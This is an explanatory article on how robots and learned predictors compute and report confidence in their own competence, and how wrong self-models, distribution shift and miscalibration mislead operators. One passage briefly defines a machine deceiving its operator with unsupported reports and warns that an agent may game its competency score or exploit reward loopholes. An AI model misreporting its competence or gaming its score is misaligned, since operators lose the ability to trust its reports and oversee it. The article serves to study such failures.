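# How a machine with a wrong model of itself reports confidence and misleads its operator

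## What a machine's competence report is and what it rests on

A competence report is an autonomous machine's statement, before, during or after a task, of how well it expects to do or has done. For example, a delivery robot tells a dispatcher that it is 90% sure of arriving, and the dispatcher lets it go. The dispatcher is the operator, the person who decides, partly on the basis of the report, whether to give the machine a task, supervise it or take over. Roboticists call this kind of reporting competency self-assessment or proficiency self-assessment. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich write in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* that the work has practical importance because people who supervise these systems often base their decisions on what the systems tell them.

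The 90% is a prediction that the robot's software calculates from a world model, the machine's representation of its surroundings and how they respond to its actions. For a delivery robot, this might be a street map with travel times and traffic figures. Part of the world model is a self-model, which represents the machine's own body, sensors, skills and error rates. It includes the battery's range and how often the camera misses a kerb. If the map does not show that a bridge is closed, or the battery has aged since an engineer entered its range, the software still returns a percentage, and the dispatcher cannot tell from looking at it that the model is wrong.

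"Arriving" also needs a definition. A competency standard is the result that counts as good enough, and someone other than the machine sets it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a doughnut delivery truck as its running example and lists several possible standards: an expected delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts, and a number of police tickets and complaints. The dispatcher might care about delivery time and a city official about tickets and complaints, and the same run can satisfy only one of them.

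A single failed delivery does not show that the 90% was wrong, since a robot with a true 90% chance fails one time in ten. But over many reports, people can test the robot's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the robot is calibrated, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%. One measure that Israelsen and colleagues discuss is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that reports 90% on every run scores 0.09 if it succeeds on 90% of them and 0.41 if it succeeds on half. But a robot that reports 10% and succeeds on one run in ten also scores 0.09, even though it fails most of its deliveries, because the score measures only how closely the reports match the outcomes. Calibration alone does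 not make a report useful either. A robot that succeeds on 80% of its deliveries and reports 80% for each of them is calibrated, but the dispatcher cannot use its reports to tell a hard delivery from an easy one.

### The decision problem behind the number

Much of the work on competence reports starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts step by step and chance has a say in what happens next. It has four parts, usually written (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states the task can be in, A the set of actions open to the agent, and R the rewards and penalties that attach to states and actions. T holds the transition probabilities:

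P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities.

In Israelsen and colleagues' example, the truck must cross a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the doughnuts. Each state consists of the truck's position and the gang's position. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The truck receives a penalty of 100 for each time step before it reaches its destination, a penalty of 1,000 if the gang catches it, and a reward of 1,000 if it arrives uncaught. These amounts are arbitrary and only express the operator's preferences. A program called a solver looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state,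 with the highest expected total reward. On a small network the solver can find the best policy exactly. On a large one it has to approximate, for example with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current state and favours the moves that turn out well. The dispatcher knows none of this in detail and can only approve the run or cancel it before it starts.

Once there is a policy, the software can simulate the delivery many times inside the model and measure the spread of results. For one road network, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations, and the truck reached its goal slightly less often than the gang caught it. They set the competency standard at a total reward of zero. To meet it with the amounts above, the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten time steps, because ten penalties of 100 cancel out the reward of 1,000.

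A Markov decision process represents both the truck and the gang in its transition probabilities, with no separate part for the self-model. One of these probabilities is the chance that the truck moves to the junction the policy selected rather than to a different neighbouring one. In two of the published experiments it is 0.7. If a real truck on an icy road went where the policy sent it only half the time, the simulated runs would still use 0.7.

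Every such number is a design assumption, and designers leave a lot out. They probably considered how the truck normally moves and how the gang normally behaves, but they may not have considered what unusual weather does to the roadside sensors that locate the gang, or whether the onboard processor stays within its working temperature on a hot, humid day. Israelsen and colleagues use "agent" only for the algorithms, models and data, and count hardware as part of the context in which the agent operates. The truck can therefore become worse at its job even though the agent, in their sense, does not change.

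### From values set by hand to values computed

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. Their indicators alerted users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making during a task. Designers coded the values by hand, using their own knowledge of where the system was likely to fail. This approach requires experts to assign a value in advance for every scenario the system could encounter, a drawback that Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) set out to remove in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*.

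Kuter and Miller tried to solve this problem in the same year. Their method searches for contingencies that would break a plan and checks whether the system could repair it. The more ways the system has to recover, the more confidence the method assigns to the plan. Because the method relies on fixed knowledge of the task, it suits only environments that people already understand well.

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which a group at the University of Colorado Boulder developed from 2016 onwards, takes the values from the decision process itself. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, given uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. The software scores several components of the decision process separately,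 hence "factorized". *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes these scores as relative to a user's expectations.

The software covers more deliveries than hand-set values did, since it can score any delivery the model can represent. But the scores now come from simulations in the planning model instead of an engineer's judgement. An engineer can lower a value for wet roads even if the planning model has no term for rain, but a simulated score cannot reflect rain until someone adds it to the model.

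Israelsen and Ahmed defend the general idea by analogy with the Kalman filter, a long-established algorithm that estimates a quantity such as position from noisy sensor readings and also computes how large its own error is likely to be. Engineers rely on that error estimate when the filter is correctly tuned, and they check the tuning by comparing the filter with simulations of the true system and with actual sensor data. The analogy is fair provided that the machine's estimate of its own error has also been checked against something outside the machine.

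### Five indicators, and what each takes for granted

The framework has five indicators, which together cover the way from the operator's request to the result.

- User intent rates how well the software has translated what the operator wants into a task and a set of rewards.
- Model validity rates how well the events that the model predicts match what the machine observes.
- Solver quality rates how good the policy is for the given model, usually by comparison with a slower and more thorough reference solver.
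- Expected outcome rates how favourable the results of that policy are likely to be, measured against the competency standard.
- Past experience rates the evidence from earlier attempts at this task and similar ones, including attempts by other machines.

The scores have their own scales and are not probabilities of success. The outcome indicator runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means the policy on average neither exceeds the standard nor falls short of it. Solver quality runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the solver does as well as the reference.

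These indicators depend on one another in a definite order. The outcome score comes from simulated runs under a particular policy, so it assumes that the solver has found a good one. Israelsen and colleagues tested a case where it had not. On a road network with several escape routes, where a properly solved policy gave high confidence, they ran a policy whose solver had not finished converging. All the simulated rewards fell below zero and the outcome indicator dropped to −1. The score was correct for that policy, but a dispatcher who saw it alone would conclude that the roads were impassable, when in fact the solver had stopped too early. The dependence is one-way, so a poor outcome score gives no reason to doubt the solver-quality score. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues compares the two scores to an athlete's ability and the athlete's prediction of how a game will end, and a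 weak and naive athlete's prediction of a win carries no weight.

Solver quality in turn presupposes a valid model, because the reference solver and the ordinary solver are compared on the same Markov decision process. Suppose the model makes the gang slower than it really is. A good solver and the reference solver both find the best policy against a slow gang, so solver quality is 1. The simulated deliveries go well, so the outcome score is high too, but both scores are correct for the gang in the model, not the real one.

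Other scores also depend on user intent. If the software has misread the operator's wishes and encoded the wrong rewards, those scores may be accurate, but for a task that nobody asked for. Past experience is harder to place, because it comes from real attempts and can include information that the model lacks. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to switch to ambushes at junctions where escape is difficult. The truck's model doesn't include this behaviour, but another company's truck may already have encountered it. A truck on its first delivery has no such record, so its score for past experience should be low even if everything else looks good.

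So far the group has worked out detailed computations for two of the five, solver quality and expected outcome, which are the two downstream ones. When Israelsen and colleagues computed solver quality in 2018, they fixed model validity, user intent and past experience at +1, which assumes a perfectly known model, a perfectly understood request and a task that the machine has met before. This is a reasonable way to begin research, and the researchers state it openly. But a high outcome score then means only that the delivery will probably go well if the model is right, and a dispatcher who sees only the score does not see that condition. Conlon and colleagues have since paired the outcome indicator with a form of model validity in mobile robots, so that a surprising event triggers a fresh assessment.

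How to merge the five scores into one number remains open. Israelsen and colleagues consider several options, including reporting the lowest score. This has an advantage over an average because the outcome score depends on the model that produced it, and an average could let a strong outcome score hide a weak model score. Reporting the lowest score only helps if the machine computes a score for the model.

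### Perceived competence, actual competence and honest error

The indicators measure perceived competence, the level of ability that follows from the machine's own model. Actual competence is how well the machine performs in the world against the same standard. Israelsen and colleagues state that high self-confidence is not, on its own, evidence that the assessment is valid. Perceived competence can be higher or lower than actual competence. For example, a truck may underrate itself and stay in the depot on nights when it could have delivered.

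They credit their framework with two safeguards. A low score upstream casts doubt on a high score downstream, and the competency standard comes from outside the machine, so the machine cannot change it. They also concede that these safeguards offer little protection, because the data behind the indicators still come largely from the agent's own representation of the task. They compare the problem with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in an area to overrate themselves in it. The comparison is useful in one respect, since both the person and the machine lack the knowledge that would expose their mistake.

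Measuring the gap requires comparing the machine's reports with its results. DARPA, the American military research agency, asked contractors in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme for several metrics. Fidelity is whether the machine accurately predicts its level of competence, and reliability is whether it then performs at the level it stated. Coverage is whether the assessment includes all the influences on competence, and correctness is whether it gets the effect of each one right. A Brier score is relevant to fidelity. It can show that a truck's forecasts are too high without showing which influence the model left out.

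A machine's report that differs from its actual competence may be an honest error or a deception, and the difference can be defined without reference to character. In an honest error, the software correctly computes a figure from its model and reports it to the operator, but the model is wrong. In a deception, the machine reports something its own computation doesn't support, because misleading the operator serves a goal of the machine or its maker. Some cases fall in between. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a designer could, even inadvertently, produce an agent that optimises its competency score or exploits loopholes in its rewards, especially if the competency standard consists only of rewards. The score would then rise without any improvement in the deliveries.

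A machine with a wrong model of itself misleads its operator through error rather than deception, so different inspections are worth making. An engineer who suspected deception could compare the figure on the dispatcher's screen with the figure in the truck's internal log. But if the truck's model predicts that it will steer correctly 70% of the time, and ice has reduced that to 50%, the two figures will still match because both come from the wrong model.

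## How a wrong model produces a confident report

A dispatcher mainly wants to know whether a delivery is likely to go well. Of the five indicators that Israelsen and colleagues propose, the expected outcome comes closest to answering this. To compute it, the software simulates the policy many times in the machine's own model, compares the results with the competency standard, and converts the comparison into a score from −1 to +1. None of these steps uses a new observation of the world, so if the model is wrong, the software can carry out every step correctly and still give a high score to a task that usually fails.

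### From simulated runs to a score

A simulated run begins at the machine's estimate of its current state. The policy supplies an action, and the software draws the next state at random according to the model's transition probabilities. These steps repeat until the task ends or time runs out. The software then records a result, z, which can be the total reward or any other measure where higher is better, such as the number of doughnuts that arrive intact. The histogram of z over thousands of runs approximates f(z), the probability distribution of the result under that policy and model.

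Israelsen and colleagues rate outcomes with a separate function that plays no part in finding the policy. Reporting the expected total reward would be simpler, since many solvers already estimate it, but they object that an average hides the spread of results. A policy that always earns 100 has the same average as one that earns 1,100 half the time and loses 900 the other half, but many operators would accept only the steady one. They also object that rewards have no natural scale. An engineer can double all of them without changing the machine's behaviour, so a total of 500 means little to a dispatcher.

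The function starts from z*, the lowest result that meets the standard. For each simulated run, the software measures how far the result lies above or below z*. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average excess, where runs below the standard count as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, where runs above the standard count as zero:

UPM = ∫ (z − z*) f(z) dz, taken over all z above z*

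LPM = ∫ (z* − z) f(z) dz, taken over all z below z*

The ratio of the upper partial moment to the lower one comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments whose gains and losses are lopsided. It also fits a finding from psychology that people judge uncertain results as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their final size. In one of the paper's artificial cases, z* is 0 and a run ends at +25 or −5 with equal probability. The upper partial moment is then 12.5 and the lower one is 2.5, so the ratio is 5.

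The ratio can grow without limit, so a further formula squeezes it into a fixed range:

I_O = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

I_O is the outcome score, and the positive number k sets how steeply it changes when gains and losses are nearly balanced. With k = 1, the ratio of 5 gives a score of 2/3. The score is +1 if every simulated run ends above the standard, −1 if every run ends below it, and 0 if the average excess equals the average shortfall.

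A score of 2/3 does not mean that the machine succeeds two times in three. In the case above, half of all runs fall short, and the score is high only because the successes are larger than the failures. Machines with very different prospects can also have the same score. Suppose one truck beats the standard by 1 in 99% of runs and misses it by 33 in the other 1%, while another beats it by 27 in 10% of runs and misses it by 1 in the other 90%. Both have a ratio of 3 and a score of 0.5. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest variants of the ratio to reduce it.

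Many tasks have only two results, success and failure, and here the score becomes much easier to read. The general version of the formula raises each excess and shortfall to a power, α. The calculations above use α = 1. With α = 0 every run counts equally, whatever its margin, so the upper partial moment is simply the probability of success, p, and the lower one is 1 − p. With k = 1, the score is then

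I_O = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The same formula holds with α = 1 if a success beats the standard by as much as a failure misses it. An operator can then recover the probability of success by adding 1 to the score and halving the result. But the same conversion would turn the 2/3 above into 83% for a task that succeeds half the time.

### A task of ten moves

Suppose a delivery robot has to make ten moves in a row, and the delivery succeeds only if none of them slips. In the robot's model, each move goes as planned with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability of ten good moves is then 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, and the score is 2 × 0.904 − 1 ≈ 0.81.

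On the real floor, each move goes as planned with probability 0.90. The probability of ten good moves is then 0.349, and the score should be −0.30. Yet the robot reports that it will probably succeed at a task it fails about two times in three. The software calculates correctly, since 0.904 is the right answer for a robot that slips on one move in a hundred.

The error in a single move is only nine percentage points, but it compounds because the delivery requires every move to succeed. The predicted and actual success rates differ by 56 points after ten moves and would differ by 71 points after 25. A test of single moves would therefore make the model look much more accurate than it is for the whole delivery. With a slip rate of either 1% or 10%, the robot usually moves correctly, and an observer who watched five or six moves could easily see no slip.

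An operator may see the score as a word instead of a number. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, translated outcome scores into words for people supervising a simulated robot. Scores of 0.75 and above became "very good" confidence, which meant that the robot expected to greatly exceed the user's expectations. Scores from −0.75 to just below −0.25 became "bad". On that scale, the robot in the example would report "very good" confidence when it should report "bad". The operator also couldn't tell from the words "very good" whether the slip rate behind them came from a thousand measured moves or from an engineer's guess.

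A larger k makes the curve steeper, so the report sounds more confident without any added evidence. With k = 2, the robot's score would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, and the score it should have reported would fall from −0.30 to −0.55, widening the gap between them.

### Simulation error and model error

More simulation can remove one kind of error from the robot's report. A finite number of random runs gives only an estimate of p, and the typical size of the sampling error is

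√(p(1 − p) / N)

where N is the number of runs. For p = 0.904, this is about 2.9 percentage points with 100 runs, the number that Conlon and colleagues used for each task, and about 0.3 points with 10,000 runs. The difference can matter to the operator. With 100 runs, about one report in six would come out below 0.75 by chance, and the robot would announce "good" confidence instead of "very good". With 10,000 runs, this would practically never happen.

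More runs don't reduce the 56-point error. They bring the estimate closer to 0.904, the success rate in the model, and the calculation never uses the real rate of 0.349. An engineer who put the usual margin of two standard errors around the result of 10,000 runs would get a range of roughly 89.8% to 91.0%, and a million runs would narrow it further. The range accurately shows how precisely the software has estimated the model's success rate. A dispatcher could easily take it as the uncertainty in the robot's real success rate, and it is far too narrow for that.

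This part of the procedure stays the same when a model learned from data replaces the engineer's figures. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a neural network on recorded sequences of states and actions to generate plausible continuations of a task. The machine observes only its starting state. From then on the network stands in for the environment, and each state it predicts becomes part of the input for predicting the next. The software sorts the finished sequences into outcomes and turns their frequencies into a report, for example that the machine has 80% confidence of reaching a target within ten minutes. No further observation corrects the forecast if it drifts away from reality. The researchers treat accuracy over long sequences as the main technical difficulty, and the ten-move example shows why,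 since an error that is hardly visible in one step can dominate the result after many.

A machine can also try to report uncertainty about the model itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022) describes one way to do this with an ensemble, a set of models that each make their own forecast. It separates aleatoric uncertainty, the chance variation that a better model would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned. This works well for the ten moves if the models disagree in the right way. Suppose half of them put the probability of a good move at 0.99 and half at 0.90. Their forecasts for the whole delivery are 90% and 35%, the average is 63%, and the outcome score drops to 0.25. The dispatcher can also tell from the gap between the forecasts that the answer depends on something the robot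 has not yet determined.

But if all the models put the figure between 0.985 and 0.995, their forecasts run from 86% to 95%. Although this range looks like a careful allowance for error, the true rate of 35% is far below it, because the spread of an ensemble covers only the possibilities its members represent.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) shows the harm in relying on an advance report when the model has gone wrong. In its experiment, a simulated rescue robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could break the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot assessed itself using a copy of the environment that had the correct rules of movement but only the craters and dust zones it already knew about. One version of the robot picked a goal at random. Another simulated the delivery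 to each goal in advance and chose the one with the highest confidence. A third did the same, but when its observations differed enough from the model's predictions, it recomputed its confidence and could change goals. Each version made 100 attempts in each setting.

When the map stayed accurate, the two versions that assessed themselves did about equally well, and both made significantly more deliveries than the random one. In the other setting, the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth time step without updating the robot's map. The version that reassessed itself made significantly more deliveries than the one that kept to its advance report. The advance simulations had been correct for the old map, and running more of them would not have revealed the new craters. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, but only for a mild form of it. The experiment took place entirely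 in simulation, and the robot's model of its own movement was exact throughout, unlike that of the robot with the wrong slip rate.

### Scoring the report against real outcomes

Someone outside the machine can expose the model error by comparing reports with results. The Brier score does this in a single number by averaging the squared errors. If the robot reports 0.904 and succeeds, the run scores 0.009. If it reports 0.904 and slips, the run scores 0.818. The robot really succeeds with probability 0.349, so its expected score is

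0.349 × 0.009 + 0.651 × 0.818 = 0.536

A robot that reported the true probability of 0.349 would have an expected score of only 0.227. Even a robot that had no model and reported 50% for every task would score 0.25.

The expected score has two parts that help to interpret it. If r is the reported probability and q the actual one, then

expected Brier score = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

For the robot, the two parts are 0.309 and 0.227. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the score to forecasting software, attributes the general form of this split to Murphy (1973). Murphy calls the first part reliability, which here measures the error in the report, and the second uncertainty, which depends only on how unpredictable the task is. His third component, resolution, is zero here because the robot gives every delivery the same probability.

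The uncertainty component makes it risky to compare scores from different tasks. The same 2026 paper cites a benchmark on which expert human forecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. A perfectly calibrated robot's score of 0.227 is worse than both, but nobody could do better on its task without information about which deliveries will slip. The robot's 0.536 should therefore be compared with the 0.227 that an accurate report would get on the same deliveries.

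The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. This removes a reason to hedge or exaggerate, but it doesn't make the estimate right. If engineers programmed the robot to choose the report with the best expected Brier score, the robot would have to compute that expectation from its own model, so it would still report 0.904.

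The outcomes used in the score must therefore come from real deliveries, or at least from something better than the model under test. Israelsen and colleagues note that researchers have calculated Brier scores for outcome indicators from both actual and simulated performance. If the simulated outcomes came from the robot's own model, the robot would succeed in 90.4% of them, and its expected score would be 0.086. That would look like excellent calibration, but it would show only that the robot's predictions match simulations from the same model. A separate simulator with the right slip rate would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to learn that rate.

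Real outcomes are slow and sometimes expensive to collect, but the operator needs only a few to detect an error this large. If the robot's 90.4% were correct, five or more failures in ten deliveries would occur in about one of every 750 sets of ten. At the true success rate, they occur in about 91% of sets. The dispatcher could therefore usually detect the error from ten real deliveries, even though 10,000 simulated ones could not reveal it. The dispatcher still wouldn't know why the robot fails, and would need far more deliveries to detect an error of five percentage points instead of 56.

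A model's error is harder to detect when it underestimates the robot. Suppose the real probability of a good move is 0.99 and the model uses 0.90. The robot reports a 35% chance of success when the true figure is 90%, and its expected Brier score would be 0.395, again much too high. But a dispatcher who sees 35% will probably cancel the delivery, leaving no outcome to score. If operators always act on the report, underconfidence can persist indefinitely without producing the kind of failures that tend to reveal overconfidence.

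### Why an external standard does not correct the prediction

Israelsen and colleagues concede that their two safeguards, indicators that check one another and a standard set from outside, offer only limited protection. The ten-move example shows how well each would work.

The indicators can help only if one of them reveals the problem. Solver quality does not, because a robot that slips may well be following the best plan available. Model validity should be low, but the statistical tests that the researchers discuss for it compare the model with records of past runs, which a robot on its first delivery does not have. For that case, they suggest checking whether the model has properties that make safe planning possible, and a model with a slip rate of 1% could easily pass. If the designers assume that the model is valid, as the group did in its early work on the outcome score, no indicator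 casts doubt on the 0.81.

The external standard stops the machine from improving its score by redefining success. If the dispatcher has decided that a single slip spoils the delivery, the software can't count a run with one slip as good enough. But the standard only sets z*, the line between acceptable and unacceptable results. The distribution f(z), which determines how many runs fall on each side, still comes from the model.

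The dispatcher could respond to doubts about the robot by choosing a different standard. The table shows what would happen if one or two slips were acceptable in a delivery.

| Standard | Success rate in the model | Reported score | Actual success rate | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | 90.4% | 0.81 | 34.9% | −0.30 |
| At most one slip | 99.6% | 0.99 | 73.6% | 0.47 |
| At most two slips | 99.99% | 1.00 | 93.0% | 0.86 |

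An easier standard raises both success rates and narrows the gap between them from 56 points to 26 and then 7. The robot does better because the task tolerates more slips, but its estimate of how often it slips is as wrong as before. Israelsen and colleagues suggest computing the score for a range of standards to produce a "confidence profile", which can show an operator how much margin the machine has. This would be useful with an accurate model, but here the profile would run from 0.81 to 1.00 and suggest that the robot could meet even the strictest standard with margin to spare.

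The same standard is more informative after the delivery, because the dispatcher can then count a slip on the real floor as a failure in the Brier score, even if it was unlikely under the model. Before the delivery, the software can apply the standard only to simulated runs, in which the robot slips on one move in a hundred.

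## Confidence learned in one setting and reported in another

Instead of guessing a slip rate, engineers can train a model on records of past deliveries, including the conditions and result of each, to predict the probability that a new delivery will succeed. This competence predictor learns from real outcomes, so its predictions would soon reflect that a robot fails two deliveries in three. But those predictions are based on the recorded deliveries, and the robot may now be working in different conditions. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which a system was built or tested and those in which it is used.

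Suppose the records cover 900 deliveries on dry roads, of which 95% succeeded, and 100 on wet roads, of which 40% succeeded. A predictor with no information about the weather reports 89.5% for every delivery. In November, half the deliveries are on wet roads, and the true success rate falls to 67.5%. The robot drives as well as before on each surface, but the predictor still reports 89.5% because nine in ten of the recorded deliveries were on dry roads.

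### Changed inputs, changed outcomes and missing features

A rain sensor would fix this predictor. The predictor would then report 95% on dry roads and 40% on wet ones, and both figures would still be right in November. Statisticians call a change covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs X, P(X), changes but the probability of each outcome Y for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Covariate shift does little harm if the records cover the new inputs well. With five wet runs in the records instead of 100, the 40% would be little better than a guess, and with none the predictor would have to extrapolate from dry roads.

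If the tyres wear down, the robot may succeed on only 20% of wet roads. The sensor readings look the same as last year, but P(Y | X) has changed, and the predictor still reports 40%. More old data about wet roads would not correct this, because all of it comes from a robot with good tyres.

Whether a shift affects the inputs or their relation to the outcome depends partly on what the machine can represent. The predictor without a rain sensor receives the same input for every delivery in November as in July, but the chance of success is lower, so P(Y | X) appears to have changed. An engineer who can see the weather knows that only the proportion of wet roads has changed.

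### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

People might expect a predictor to become less certain as conditions move away from its records. Many neural networks do the opposite. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer, here success and failure, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

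1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, the scores are piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, the last linear piece continues forever, and the score difference d grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose the records cover speeds up to 6 km/h, faster runs arrived on time more often, and d is 2 at 6 km/h. If d grows in proportion to speed, the network reports 99.995% confidence that the robot will arrive on time at 30 km/h, although the robot would tip over when cornering at that speed.

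Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some answer approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two answers have identical coefficients within any piece, which ordinary training practically guarantees. With temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by one constant, the same thing happens farther from the training data. With a constant of 2, the confidence at 30 km/h drops to 99.3%, but at 60 km/h it is back at 99.995%.

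The result depends on the type of network. Radial basis function networks compute their scores from the distance to stored examples. Far from all of these examples, the scores approach zero and the confidence approaches 50% each for success and failure. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, whereas a camera pixel has a minimum and a maximum value. Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that drew confident answers, and they reduced the problem by training networks to give even probabilities on such images. However, their theorem is about extreme inputs, and a delivery robot is more likely to encounter fog than an input a thousand times outside its range.

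### What happens to calibration under milder shifts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured milder cases in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing several methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. They distorted two standard image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One of their measures was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

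Newer image models still have this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), each with a simple classifier on top. On clear satellite and aerial images, the classifiers were right 84% of the time on average, and the calibration error was below 0.04 for both specialised and general-purpose encoders. Accuracy fell to 34% under simulated cloud of medium strength and to 15% under the heaviest cloud. The calibration error then ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, and almost all of them were overconfident. An encoder's calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted its ranking under cloud, so a buyer could not have used the usual tests to choose a safe one.

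The standard remedies did little. For encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, temperature scaling left the average error under medium cloud at 0.40. Ensembles helped somewhat, but made one encoder worse in the heaviest cloud. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that models its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also tested passing the models' least confident 10% of answers to a person. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers on clear images, but the gain shrank to about zero under strong distortion, because many wrong answers came with high confidence and would be missed by a dispatcher who checked only the doubtful reports.

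Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found more hopeful results under real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or region. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, calibration improved most reliably when they fitted the temperature with added photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten ordinary images. This simple step worked as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse, and it was better to calibrate each member normally before combining them.

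These two studies are reasonably consistent. A single temperature lowers all confidence by the same rule, which helps if accuracy falls moderately everywhere, but it can't pick out the confident errors in heavy cloud. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration in the original conditions, so a robot corrected in this way may report too little confidence on its most familiar routes.

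Some recent papers report better calibration under shift. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives a calibration error of 2.36% on a benchmark of tissue slides, the lowest in its comparison, though its method was only competitive on two other real shifts. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower errors than most rival methods at every strength of distortion on two image collections. So shift doesn't always ruin calibration. But these methods were tested on shifts that researchers had already collected, and an operator can't assume that the next one will resemble them.

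### The guarantee of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors, rather than the model's own probabilities, to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose a robot predicts its delivery times, and an engineer has records of 99 past deliveries that weren't used to train the model. The engineer lists the prediction errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 95th is 12 minutes. If the robot now predicts 40 minutes, it reports a range of 28 to 52 minutes.

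The justification needs no assumption about how good the model is. It needs exchangeability, which means that the 99 old deliveries and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the list, and the chance that it is among the smallest 95 is 95%. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(Y lies in the reported range) ≥ 1 − α

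This holds for any model, though a bad one gets wider ranges. The coverage is an average over all deliveries, so a robot's ranges could cover 99% of dry runs and 59% of wet ones and still reach 95% overall if one run in ten is wet.

In winter, a new delivery is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The 12 minutes still correctly summarize the summer's errors, but the guarantee no longer sets any lower limit on coverage. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how far coverage can fall when conditions change. It tested 95% ranges from 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering datasets. On new cases from the original conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under conditions with little or no counterpart in the training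 data, such as concrete older than any training specimen, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range. The three conformal methods among them covered 48%, 56% and 75%.

In one of the datasets, models learned the heating needs of buildings with windows up to a certain size, then had to predict them for buildings with larger windows. Methods based on decision trees return the same value for everything beyond the edge of their data, so two of them predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, while the true average was 25.4. The ranges from tree-based methods, with or without conformal calibration, contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of cases. The calibration had set how much to widen the ranges using buildings for which the predictions were about right, so it widened them too little for buildings with larger windows.

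Engineers can partly repair the guarantee for covariate shift. Weighted conformal prediction weights each old case by how much more common inputs like it have become in the new setting. If the old cases provide too little evidence about a new input, the method returns an infinite range, which amounts to no answer. Under the hard shifts, it did this 85% of the time on average. For the old concrete, it gave a finite range in 3% of cases, and only 67% of those ranges contained the true value. An infinite range is probably right when there is no relevant evidence, but it is little help to an operator who needs an answer for most tasks.

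Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions. Lawal and colleagues had many readings from each of many aircraft engines. When they calibrated on readings from engines that the model had also trained on, coverage of new engines dropped by 2 to 6 percentage points, because a familiar engine is easier to predict. A delivery company that wants the report to hold for a new robot should likewise calibrate on robots that the model has not trained on.

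### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach is to check whether each input resembles the training data before relying on the reported confidence. Some detectors measure the distance from the new input to the nearest training example. Others estimate density, or how common similar inputs were in training. Ensemble methods measure disagreement between models, on the assumption that models trained on the same data will differ on inputs unlike that data.

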